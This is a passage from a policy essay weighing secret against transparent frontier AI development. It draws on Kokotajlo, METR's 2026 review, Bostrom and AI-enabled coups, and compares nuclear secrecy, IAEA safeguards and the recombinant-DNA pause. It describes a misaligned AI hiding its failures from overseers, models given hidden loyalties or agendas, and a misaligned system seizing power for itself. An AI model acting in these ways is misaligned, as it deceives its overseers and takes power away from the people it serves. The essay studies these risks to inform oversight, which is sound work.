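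Companies already use models internally before announcing them, but they announced some capabilities quickly in 2026. Nobody knows whether they would treat human-level AI differently.

If advanced AI were developed in secret, very few people would judge whether it was safe. Kokotajlo expects a few dozen staff to do the safety work, and a similarly small group of company leaders and White House officials to decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Those leaders and officials would have to decide whether the AI should always obey its official instructions, or should refuse and alert the public if its owners became corrupt. They might also have to choose between a powerful system and a weaker, more expensive one whose thoughts people could monitor. Kokotajlo thinks the White House would consult few outside experts, because each of them could leak information.

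*Total research transparency would be nice*, by a researcher at the evaluator METR, gives some first-hand evidence for this step. It describes how METR questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta in 2026 for a report on the risk of losing control of AI. METR had to show in advance that each question bore on misalignment, so it could ask whether a model reasoned in a form that people cannot read, but could not ask a company to describe its training in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact whatever they wanted. A friend of the researcher compared the process to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors. For months, only a small group within METR could discuss all the material. When more people saw it, they raised many considerations that the group had missed.

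This is one participant's account, and METR's work would be easier with more access. But these companies had agreed to the review, and a secret project would probably tell outsiders less.

Kokotajlo then argues that the small group could miss a serious alignment failure. Most failures stay visible until someone fixes them, but in some the system tries to stop people from noticing. A single failure of that kind could be catastrophic once the AI is more capable than its overseers and has wide access to their computers. The system might have unintended goals, have the right goals only in familiar conditions, or pursue exactly the intended goals with terrible effects that nobody foresaw. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a misaligned system whose overseers believe it is aligned, partly because they do not want to think that they took a huge risk. His rough probabilities for each kind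 of misalignment are of little use, because they add up to 95% and two of the labels match nothing in his list.

The incidents of 2026 support the weaker claim that insiders miss problems. They do not show whether catastrophe is the most likely outcome, because the models involved were not generally more capable than their overseers.

The last step, about power, is entirely a forecast. If the system were aligned, the few people in charge could tell it to help them take over the US government, and later the world. Kokotajlo hopes they would share power instead, but he also says that leaders who feared prosecution for reckless decisions might be tempted to ask their AI how to avoid a trial.

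### Why he changed his mind, and what he would disclose

Kokotajlo no longer thinks openness is harmful, partly because he believes rivals already race about as hard as they can. He also says he had thought of openness as publishing code and weights, and had overlooked arrangements in which the public sees capabilities and safety evidence while the weights stay secure. Finally, he had assumed that the way to prevent a seizure of power was for good people to build the technology first, but he now expects that even good people would be tempted.

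His belief about rivals is more doubtful, since OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort shows that news can at least change what a rival works on.

Kokotajlo first proposes that chief executives publicly state that training human-level AI in secret would be unsafe and unethical, and promise not to do it even if it turns out to be possible. Companies would then commit themselves, or governments would require them, to disclose internal test scores, publish a safety case and give outside researchers monitored access. Employees could criticise the safety case on social media without asking the company first. Kokotajlo estimates that this would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the safety work. Ten thousand outside researchers would outnumber a team of three dozen by almost 300 to one, although many would know less about the model than the people who built it.

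He concedes that the same small group would still make the decisions and that he is more confident in his diagnosis than in any particular policy.

Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball had earlier proposed more modest disclosures in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). A company would report that it had reached a major new capability, but not how. It would also publish the goals it trains its models to follow and a redacted safety case, which no regulator would have to approve. The law would protect employees who reported lawbreaking or extreme risks. Ball and Kokotajlo disagreed about a California AI safety bill that the governor had just vetoed, so their joint proposal suggests that such rules could attract support from both sides.

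By July 2026, Kokotajlo's group wanted much more transparency. Its Plan A would delay superintelligence to 2040, and Axios' *First look* (2026) lists greater transparency from AI companies as one of the ways to do this. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* calls its preferred version "total research transparency". Nearly all code, algorithms and experiments at frontier projects would be public, and anyone could buy computing time to run experiments on unfinished models. The weights and some of the training data would stay inside the data centres.

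To make theft harder, the plan limits outgoing data to about one megabyte a second and publishes a copy of everything that leaves. A thief using the whole connection would need about 12 days to send out a one-terabyte model. The limit alone would not stop a patient thief, but because the copies are public, the thief would also have to disguise the weights as ordinary research data.

### The case for secrecy

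Almost everyone in this debate wants developers to protect their model weights from theft, but the protection is weak. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that both companies are at or just below level 3 on a five-level scale from RAND, a research institute. A company at level 3 can keep out criminal gangs but cannot reliably stop a government's hackers. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both companies below level 3. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies have been recruiting from US intelligence to defend themselves.

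These reports justify stronger security for model weights but not secrecy about safety tests. They also somewhat weaken the argument that secrecy keeps China uninformed, because a government that can steal the weights can probably steal the test results too. Secrecy would then mainly keep the results from the developer's own public. Kokotajlo adds that reading a safety case would not help a rival move faster.

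Present security may, however, be enough to stop criminals from stealing a model's weights. If so, a developer that publishes the weights gives criminals something they could not have stolen. Monitored access for researchers is less risky, but researchers may need a version of the model without the filters that make it refuse dangerous requests. Among ten thousand users, a few might share their access or have it stolen. The developer could reduce this risk by limiting how much each person can use the model and checking a sample of their use.

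Openness can also help rivals. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale through distillation, which trains one model on another's answers (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). Outsiders cannot distil a model that never leaves the company, so keeping it internal protects a lead. But the models in this case were already on sale, and a company that sells access to millions of customers cannot easily object that a safety report would reveal too much.

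Publishing the research itself would be a bigger gift to rivals. Kokotajlo's group made rough guesses of how much new algorithmic knowledge would leak to hidden projects under three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|
| Nearly all research is public | About 67% |
| Researchers work behind a security barrier but can go home, and auditors publish redacted reports | About 47% |
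| Researchers and auditors cannot leave or send messages out | About 14% |

The group admits that its members are not security experts. If the guesses are roughly right, ordinary confidentiality prevents less than a third of the leakage that full publication would cause, because researchers carry ideas in their heads. The group accepts the extra leakage because it worries more about badly informed regulation than about hidden projects. A commenter on *AI 2040* worries more about leaks, because researchers who can communicate freely might publish an algorithm so efficient that nobody needs a giant data centre to build superhuman AI, which would leave inspectors who count chips with little to find.

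Fear of public panic is another common reason for secrecy. Bostrom writes in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that some experts fear a wide public debate about AI would generate "more heat than light", and they point to Europe's arguments over genetically modified crops. Supporters of direct democracy reply that programmers, executives and officials have their own interests and should not settle such matters among themselves. There is little evidence of panic so far. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #78*, describe nationwide protests against data centres in July 2026, which are ordinary politics even if developers dislike them.

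Safety findings can reveal capabilities too, as the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview did. Ball and Kokotajlo suggest that a government institute could announce a new capability without naming the company. With so few frontier developers, rivals might guess which one it was, but they would be less sure. Compulsory publication could also lead to what the *AI 2040 transparency plan* calls "safety theater", in which companies avoid research whose results might embarrass them. A confidential evaluator would help if it could choose some of the tests itself.

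### Which kinds of openness help?

Bostrom's paper usefully distinguishes between kinds of openness. Sharing existing software has small short-term benefits, because more people can use it at little cost. Over a longer period, requiring every company to share its ideas might reduce investment in research, because companies would earn less from their discoveries. But it would also save them from duplicating one another's work and fighting over patents. Bostrom could not tell which effect would be larger, but he thought a single developer's choice to share more would probably speed up progress.

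The long-term analysis concerns how to make very advanced AI do what its designers intend and how to ensure that those who control it serve the common good. How much the speed of AI progress matters depends partly on values. Nearly 1% of the world's population dies each year, so faster progress could be very valuable to people alive today if AI cured diseases or extended life. Someone who gives future generations equal weight would care more about avoiding a catastrophe that prevented them from existing.

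Bostrom's main objection to openness is that it shrinks the leading developer's advantage, which makes it harder to pause for safety. Suppose Heron is nearly finished, but its safety controls need six months of work that nobody could have done earlier. A developer with a nine-month lead can do that work and still finish first. If everyone has the same code, its lead may be only two months, and a less careful developer will overtake it while it does the work. A larger lead also lets a developer use a safety method that makes the model much slower and still stay ahead. This is the best safety argument for secrecy, but it works only if the leader uses its lead for safety, and outsiders can't check that if the whole project is secret.

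Bostrom also argues that outside reviewers would improve safety work more than they would speed up the rest of development. Developers get frequent, objective feedback about what a system can do but much less about whether it is safe, so they can fool themselves about safety more easily. This argument supports Kokotajlo's concern about small groups and fits METR's experience.

His conclusions differ for each kind of information:

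| What developers share | Bostrom's assessment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Good now, possibly dangerous near the end of the race | It removes the leader's chance to pause |
| Safety methods and risk analysis | Good, if they reveal little else | Outsiders can help and can correct bias |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed | People can prepare, but rivals may race harder |
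| Goals, plans and governance | Generally good | Rivals have less to fear from a project they understand |

Bostrom does not separately assess openness about training data. He notes that developers would differ mainly in their data and compute if they all had the same algorithms. Developers could also be open about their science early on and stop later, which would avoid most of the danger. But a company that keeps the option of becoming secretive cannot credibly promise to share the benefits of advanced AI, and that promise was one of the main attractions of openness.

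A post from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, reduces these distinctions to two groups, technical information (papers, data and code) and strategic information (goals, forecasts and the membership of ethics boards). Kokotajlo's 2025 proposals mostly concern safety evidence and capabilities, and Bostrom rated openness about these as good or mixed. Total research transparency would also mean publishing the science and code, which Bostrom considered most dangerous late in a race. Plan A combines this transparency with an agreement between the United States and China to limit the pace of development, so a leader would have less need of a private advantage to slow down. Bostrom's objection applies in full if there is no such agreement.

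AI developers have become more secretive since Bostrom wrote. Open-source approaches still seemed to be on the rise in 2017, according to Chatham House, a British policy institute. In 2024, Ball and Kokotajlo wrote that the largest companies rarely published their most advanced research. Bostrom asked whether developers that were already open should share more, while critics now ask how much secretive developers should have to reveal.

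### When could secrecy be justified?

In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Bill Hibbard (2016) hoped that people would object to secret, large-scale AI projects so strongly that governments would stop them and the best researchers would refuse to join. He thought early human-level AI would be hard to hide because of the computing resources it would need and its interactions with the world. He most feared AI that influenced people through subtle persuasion in everyday conversation. He also thought AI was complicated enough for companies to gain control of their regulators unless an informed public was watching.

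Hibbard's model was the anger of Volkswagen owners after they learned that the company's emissions software did not do what Volkswagen had claimed. The cars were widely driven, but their owners became angry only after somebody exposed the software. The public can punish a company for a secret only after inspectors or whistleblowers reveal it, or disclosure rules force the company to do so.

Ben Goertzel was building open-source AI himself, but in *Transparent AGI* (2016) he accepted that leaving a particular system with a chosen group might be safer. He thought this depended on how good the group's intentions were, how many capable but malicious or careless people were around, and how much computing power the system needed. It also depended on whether the rest of the world would fight over being shut out, and who would win. Secrecy would make most sense if human-level AI depended on one simple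 trick that would let anyone who learned it leap ahead, and if the group that knew the trick was trustworthy.

Goertzel expected human-level AI to combine many parts and take years to build. He argued that secrets would then leak as employees changed jobs, and that a large, varied community could improve the system in ways a company with narrow commercial goals would miss. He did not claim his argument was conclusive.

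Today's frontier models fit his second picture better. They need huge amounts of compute and many small technical improvements, so knowing the methods is not enough to build one. An unexpectedly efficient algorithm, the kind the commenter on *AI 2040* worries about, would mean that a simple trick could be enough after all, which would strengthen the case for secrecy. Even then, the condition about trust would remain. Hibbard asked how anyone knows that a supposedly good developer really is good, and outsiders have no way to check this when the project is secret.

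### Loyal machines and the seizure of power

The fullest study of how a few people might exploit such a position is *AI-enabled coups*, published in 2025 by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. People who seize power normally need soldiers, officials and many others to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. AI that could do their work would remove that obstacle. *AI-enabled coups* identifies three dangers. Leaders could openly replace staff with AI that is loyal only to them. Developers could build hidden loyalties into systems that governments and armies later rely on. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is exceptionally good at planning, persuasion, hacking or weapons design.

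Secrecy directly worsens the second and third dangers. If outsiders could examine every step of training, a developer would have trouble hiding a loyalty in a model, and if they knew what the newest systems could do, they could demand access or prepare defences. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* says xAI and Google appear to have occasionally given models hidden agendas, blatantly enough for people to notice. But a slanted chatbot is far less serious than a disloyal army, and nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind, so the argument relies on what is known about ordinary coups and on forecasts of what AI will be able to do.

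A commenter on the study adds that a human coup could lead to an AI takeover. The plotters would have to trust their AI systems with enormous power and could not easily ask other people to check the systems, so a misaligned one could seize power for itself.

Confidential oversight helps less with concentrated power than with technical errors, because the officials who receive the information may be the ones abusing their power. In the version of Plan A with redacted reports, government auditors might ignore a model's political bias because they had the same bias. A court or legislature that never saw the evidence could not tell whether a regulator was protecting the public or punishing a company it disliked.

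Public development may not spread power either. The first commenter on Kokotajlo's essay argues that power will belong to whoever chooses the AI's goals, and that no existing procedure lets humanity as a whole make that choice. If the developers went public, the president might take over the project. Bostrom also thought that openness about capabilities would make nationalisation more likely, since a government would know when to step in. He was more worried than Kokotajlo about a world with many independent AI powers. If it became cheap to engineer a devastating microbe and expensive to defend against it, each additional group with the technology would raise the chance that somebody released one.

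Ball and Kokotajlo also object to secrecy even if nobody behaves badly. They argue that it would be incompatible with republican government for only a few companies and senior officials to know about systems that could change the world. This is a claim about legitimacy, meaning whether the people affected have good reason to accept a decision. Evidence can show how those people react to secrecy, but not how much say they ought to have.

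The table compares the likely outcomes when developers keep their weights secure. Evidence counts as moderate if it includes real cases, and as weak if it consists mainly of arguments or forecasts. None of it is strong, because nobody has compared similar AI projects under different kinds of oversight.

| Outcome | Public oversight | Confidential oversight | No oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undetected errors | Probably fewest, unless companies avoid embarrassing tests. **Weak to moderate:** wider readership brought new points to METR's review. | Fewer than with no checks, but evaluators may ask too little. **Moderate:** Anthropic found its fourth incident while collecting records for METR. | Probably most. **Moderate:** companies overlooked serious incidents for weeks or months in 2026. |
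| Misuse | Slightly more risk if reports reveal dangerous methods. **Weak:** no known case isolates this effect. | Fewer details reach criminals, but evaluators' files become another target. **Weak:** argument only. | Criminals learn least, but nobody outside checks security. **Moderate** on poor security against states; **weak** on how much misuse would follow. |
| Concentrated power | Probably lowest, though a government may take over. **Weak:** forecasts that conflict. | Companies have less freedom, but informed officials gain power. **Weak:** argument only. | Probably highest. **Weak:** reasoning from ordinary coups. |
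| Legitimacy | Highest, if people can also influence decisions. **Weak** on how they would react. | Depends on trust in the evaluator. **Weak:** argument only. | Lowest. **Weak** on public reaction; the rest is a moral judgement. |

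## What did secrecy and inspection achieve with nuclear technology?

Most of the evidence about secrecy in AI is arguments and forecasts, but nuclear technology has a record of more than eighty years. In that time, scientists censored themselves, the United States ran a huge secret project, diplomats proposed international ownership of the dangerous work, and inspectors tried to stop civilian programmes from becoming military ones.

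### Szilard's attempt to keep fission unpublished

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began to worry about nuclear explosives in 1933, before anyone knew of a reaction that could power one. He realised that if a neutron could make an atomic nucleus release two more neutrons, the reaction might multiply. Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that Szilard patented the idea, persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, and suggested in 1935 that physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable and found scientific secrecy alien.

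In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, heard about fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei when neutrons hit them. He asked Enrico Fermi at Columbia University to keep fission research secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious. Fermi thought a chain reaction was unlikely and that a careful scientist should play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it safer to assume it would happen.

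Physicists next had to find out whether fission released new neutrons. According to Weart, only two groups were then testing this, one at Columbia and one under Frédéric Joliot in Paris. By mid-March both had detected the neutrons, and the French had published. No one had yet published the more useful figure, the number of neutrons per fission. Szilard's friends proposed that physicists send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, and that the journals delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange copies. The Columbia group held back its papers, and two prominent British physicists promised support.

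Joliot refused. He believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, which two refugees without senior posts seemed to be promoting. If others published first, his group might lose the credit and the money for its work on nuclear power. He also expected copies to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. In April his group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). British and German scientists soon alerted their governments, which began to support research.

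The pact failed even though it needed very few members. Joliot was in much the same position as an AI company asked to slow down without any assurance about its rivals.

A second attempt to withhold fission research succeeded in 1940, when war had changed physicists' minds and they no longer needed French consent. Szilard withheld his own paper on reactors. He also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay one that, without Turner realising it, described the easiest route to a bomb, through the element later named plutonium. In June Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Authors would eventually get credit, with the original date. Within weeks Breit's committee, doing a job the government had declined, controlled all American publication on the subject, about eighteen months before the United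 States entered the war.

### Did the withheld graphite measurement matter?

The most famous secret from this period was how few neutrons graphite absorbs. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few, which meant that graphite, a form of carbon, might work. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the senior physicist at Columbia, decided to keep it secret. The following January the German physicist Walther Bothe measured a much higher figure, and German scientists came to rely on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart suggests that publishing the American figure might have changed the course of the war.

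Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, give good reason to doubt this. They recalculated the wartime measurements with modern data and found that Bothe's graphite really was unsuitable. Its neutron absorption cross section was 7.7 millibarns, against 4.1 for the best graphite in the first American reactor, mainly because it contained more boron. The Americans made their graphite from an unusually pure petroleum coke they had found in Pennsylvania. Germany had stopped receiving American petroleum coke in January 1940, and its steelmakers were desperately short of all types of coke.

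Germany also learned much of what it could have learned from the American figure. Wilhelm Hanle detected the boron within months of Bothe's test. In its February 1942 review, the German army acknowledged the impurities but judged it practically impossible to make purer carbon. Keeping the figure secret therefore probably made little difference to the German programme, and it may have misled an ally, since British scientists also thought carbon an unlikely choice.

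A case study summarised in *New report* (2015), from the AI safety research institute MIRI, concludes that Szilard's efforts as a whole probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average across the ways events might have gone. This is compatible with the graphite evidence, because nobody in 1940 knew which secret Germany would be able to use, and Turner's paper might have been more valuable than the carbon figure.

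In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from Western journals, concluded from this that a secret project was under way, and wrote to Stalin about it.

How useful a secret is to a rival depends on what else the rival lacks. The carbon figure would have been of limited use to a country without pure coke. Similarly, a better training method would be of limited use to an AI developer without enough chips, but far more useful to one that already had a large data centre.

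### Whom the Manhattan Project kept in the dark

The American bomb project cost about $2 billion and employed well over 100,000 people, most of whom did not know what they were making. The public learned of it when the United States bombed Hiroshima. Harry Truman, the vice-president, learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. Congress funded the project, though most members did not know it existed. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson, describes how officials briefed a few congressional leaders in 1944, who then helped to pass the funding inside larger military budgets.

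Soviet intelligence knew much more about the bomb than Congress did. The historian Wellerstein (2013) remarks in *Narratives of Manhattan Project secrecy* that the secret was not well kept if the aim was to stop the Soviet Union from learning nearly everything about the bomb. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet programme, drew up requests for technical information and assessed what Klaus Fuchs and other spies sent back, according to a history of Soviet atomic espionage from the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute. He could in effect put questions to the American laboratories, which an ordinary member of Congress could not do.

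A handful of physicists also settled the project's most alarming safety question. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might start nitrogen in the air fusing and burn the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe calculated that this was virtually impossible, and the work went on. Teller and two colleagues set out the argument in a Los Alamos report in August 1946, a year after the first test. They found that heat would escape faster than the reaction could produce it, but recommended further work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

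The physicists were right, so secrecy did no harm in this case, but that does not show the procedure was safe. In 1954 American weapons designers wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would add almost nothing to the yield of a hydrogen bomb test, and the yield was 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 or so. Nobody outside the project could have caught a similar mistake in 1942, or objected to taking the risk. The ignition question was also easier than most questions about AI safety, because physicists could answer it from known physics before the test.

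*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) shows how secrecy also damaged decisions after the war. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, controlled who knew what and could win arguments by pointing to his opponents' ignorance. He persuaded Truman that the American monopoly would last a long time. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who led wartime science policy, had advised in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, but secrecy rules stifled their disagreement with Groves. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test.

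Even military planners lacked basic facts. One plan from January 1946 called for 196 atomic bombs, including reserves, to attack 17 Soviet cities, but the United States had about seven at the end of that year.

### Why the first control plan distrusted inspection

In January 1946 the US government asked five consultants, including Robert Oppenheimer, how the world might control atomic energy. They wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. The group began by trying to design an inspection system and concluded unanimously that inspection alone would fail.

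Their reasoning started from the overlap between peaceful and military work. A country that enriches uranium for power stations has already done much of what a bomb requires. If countries may run enrichment plants as long as they promise not to make weapons, their neighbours have only that promise to rely on, and the fear that a neighbour is cheating gives each country a reason to cheat too.

Inspectors could not remove that fear. They would have to know as much about the technology as the people they were watching, or they might not recognise a plant built on an unfamiliar principle. For one type of uranium enrichment plant, a single plant would need 300 inspectors. Inspectors would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of scientists, probably including students. Barnard and colleagues doubted that able people would take on this "immense and dreary task", and expected the host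 country to resent the inspectors.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed taking the dangerous activities out of national control. An Atomic Development Authority would run the plants that made bomb material, do its own research, and own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, as the chapter on raw materials explains. Countries could still do safer work, such as using small research reactors. This would make inspection simpler, because any uranium mine or enrichment plant that the authority did not run would be illegal, whatever its purpose.

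The authority would also spread its plants among several countries. If the arrangement collapsed, no country could seize them all.

The plan depended on the physical fact that uranium was indispensable. Barnard and colleagues admitted that control would be vastly harder if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron. *Liminal 1946* (2013), a post on Wellerstein's blog Restricted Data, notes that the plan relied explicitly on physical control of materials and not on secrecy. The United States would release its knowledge in stages. The committee overseeing the consultants estimated that the first disclosures might save a capable country at most one year out of five. In the same months, however, Congress added strict secrecy rules to the domestic law on atomic energy.

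The plan's designers assumed that the authority could "denature" nuclear fuel so that countries could use it in power stations but not in bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that this is not possible.

### How Baruch changed the plan, and why it failed

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal to the United Nations. In his speech of June 1946, *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch kept the international authority but demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, with no Security Council veto to protect them. He wanted to avoid long debate because a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months.

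The designers of the original plan had deliberately left out penalties because they did not want to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Baruch also left more of the mining and refining to private companies, and wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this order as a hidden American veto, since the Soviet Union would reveal its secrets early while the United States could still back out with little loss.

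Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported at the time that delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". The clause may also have been worthless, because the only real penalty against a great power was war, and no voting rule could make war easier.

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, then consider how to check compliance. Only the United States had atomic weapons at the time. In December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet veto in the Security Council prevented adoption.

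A better draft would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, based on documents from Stalin's files, shows that Stalin approved a Soviet proposal for permanent international inspection in November 1946. But he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, and Gromyko later said he was certain that Stalin would never have given it up. Each side wanted the other to take the first irreversible step, and the United States would not surrender its bombs while it feared the Soviet army in Europe.

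Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes that limited, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a powerful monopoly. Later history gives this some support.

### How nuclear safeguards work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that countries do not divert it to weapons. It does not own mines or enrichment plants. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, every party except the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts the agency's safeguards on all its nuclear material.

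The country first declares its material and the design of its plants, and then keeps accounts much as a bank does. For each plant and period, the material unaccounted for is

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50, sends out 45 and has 104 left, so one kilogram is missing. Inspectors check the accounts by counting containers, weighing them and analysing samples. They also leave seals and cameras to show whether anyone moved the material between visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency looks for the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for one bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

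Material accounting works best when a plant holds little material or keeps it in countable pieces. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and can measure it only to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors have to use cameras and seals to compensate for this uncertainty.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the treaty and let inspectors into its declared reactors, where they found no nuclear material missing. During the 1980s it also ran a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly in undeclared buildings on the same site the inspectors were visiting. One of its main methods used giant electromagnets. Few people were looking for this method because the Americans had used it during the Second World War and then abandoned it as inefficient. This comes close to the problem Barnard and colleagues had foreseen.

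The agency discovered the scale of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, when the Security Council gave inspectors the right to search almost anywhere. That June, the inspectors photographed lorries carrying the magnets away while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

In Parshall's terms, the inspectors had checked the correctness of Iraq's declarations but not their completeness. The agency had a legal right to ask for special inspections elsewhere, but it needed a reason to suspect a particular place.

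The Additional Protocol, which the agency approved in 1997, addressed this gap. A country that accepts it must also declare its uranium mines, its research on making nuclear fuel even if it involves no nuclear material, and its manufacture and export of key equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site they are already inspecting. They can also wipe surfaces and analyse the dust, which may contain traces of enriched uranium long after the equipment has gone.

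The protocol is voluntary. More than 140 states have brought it into force, but Iran stopped applying it in 2021. Inspections can also detect a violation without ending it. In 1992, samples from North Korea showed that the country had probably made more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea refused a special inspection, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

### How many countries built the bomb

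Maas counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes, but only ten countries have built the weapons, and nine have them today. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory.

Safeguards only partly explain why more countries don't have nuclear weapons. Some governments found a bomb too expensive, and others relied on an ally's weapons or gave in to pressure. Inspectors played no part in South Africa's decision to give up its weapons, but they confirmed afterwards that it had done so. Such confirmation is valuable because a country that has given up a weapon wants its neighbours to believe it.

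### Where the comparison with AI holds

Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the events of 1946 are a single case, and they list many ways in which AI differs from nuclear technology. Four matters bear most directly on inspection:

| | Nuclear technology | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable material | A bomb needs kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium | Chips are countable, but a given capability needs fewer each year |
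| Ownership | Governments controlled and paid for the early work | Private companies lead |
| Civilian demand | Small and uncertain in 1946 | Large and already profitable |
| Copying | Every bomb needs new material | A copy of the weights needs only storage, though running it takes chips |

The biggest weakness in the analogy between nuclear material and AI is that model weights can be copied. Nuclear accounting works because stolen plutonium is missing from the stock, but someone who steals a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. Chips are a closer equivalent to uranium, and proposals for verifying AI agreements treat them that way. But 25 kilograms of uranium-235 is as dangerous now as it was in 1970, while a fixed limit on training compute allows more capable models every year unless governments lower it.

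Ownership and civilian demand affect what governments can agree to. In 1946 an international authority could have taken over an industry that barely existed. A similar body for AI would have to take data centres from companies whose customers use them every day. Private ownership also makes oversight easier in one way, because a government can impose rules on a company more easily than one great power can impose them on another. The licensing of nuclear plants is a separate, more modest precedent.

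The case for letting inspectors look beyond declared sites applies well to AI. Iraq kept honest accounts in one building and enriched uranium in another, and an AI developer could likewise report accurately on one data centre and train an undeclared model in another. The idea of making undeclared activity illegal in itself also applies well, at least while the largest training runs are easy to notice.

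Secrecy harmed American decisions for reasons that were not specific to nuclear technology. Groves was a capable administrator with better information than almost anyone, but he was badly wrong about the Soviet Union, partly because few people were in a position to correct him. The head of a secret AI project would have the same information advantage in arguments and would be at least as hard to correct.

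## What happened in biology, chemistry and cryptography?

Secret work in biology or cryptography leaves fewer traces than building a nuclear bomb, which takes rare materials and large industrial plants. A biologist can do dangerous work in an ordinary laboratory, and a cryptographer may need only a computer. These fields are therefore a harder test of whether rules can influence research that outsiders cannot easily see.

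### The recombinant-DNA pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues objected, and Berg put the experiment off. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking laboratories everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment until somebody had assessed the risks. The letter had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied.

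About 150 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what should replace the pause. Journalists, lawyers and Soviet scientists also attended. Participants agreed that riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and that a few experiments would stay off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines along these lines. Laboratories that broke them could lose their grants. Private companies did not have to follow the guidelines, though most said they would.

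The public had some say as well. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, delayed some of Harvard's work in 1976 and asked a board of residents to review it. The board let the work go ahead with extra safeguards.

In early 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to copy the rat insulin gene, broke the rules by using a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the results and repeated the work with approved material. The public learned of the violation months later from the journal Science.

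The NIH began relaxing its rules in the late 1970s, as experiments showed no special danger. Asilomar is good evidence that competing scientists can stop when a respected group asks them to. But they stopped for only seven months, the field was small, and few of them had products to sell yet. The organisers also left biological weapons off the agenda.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

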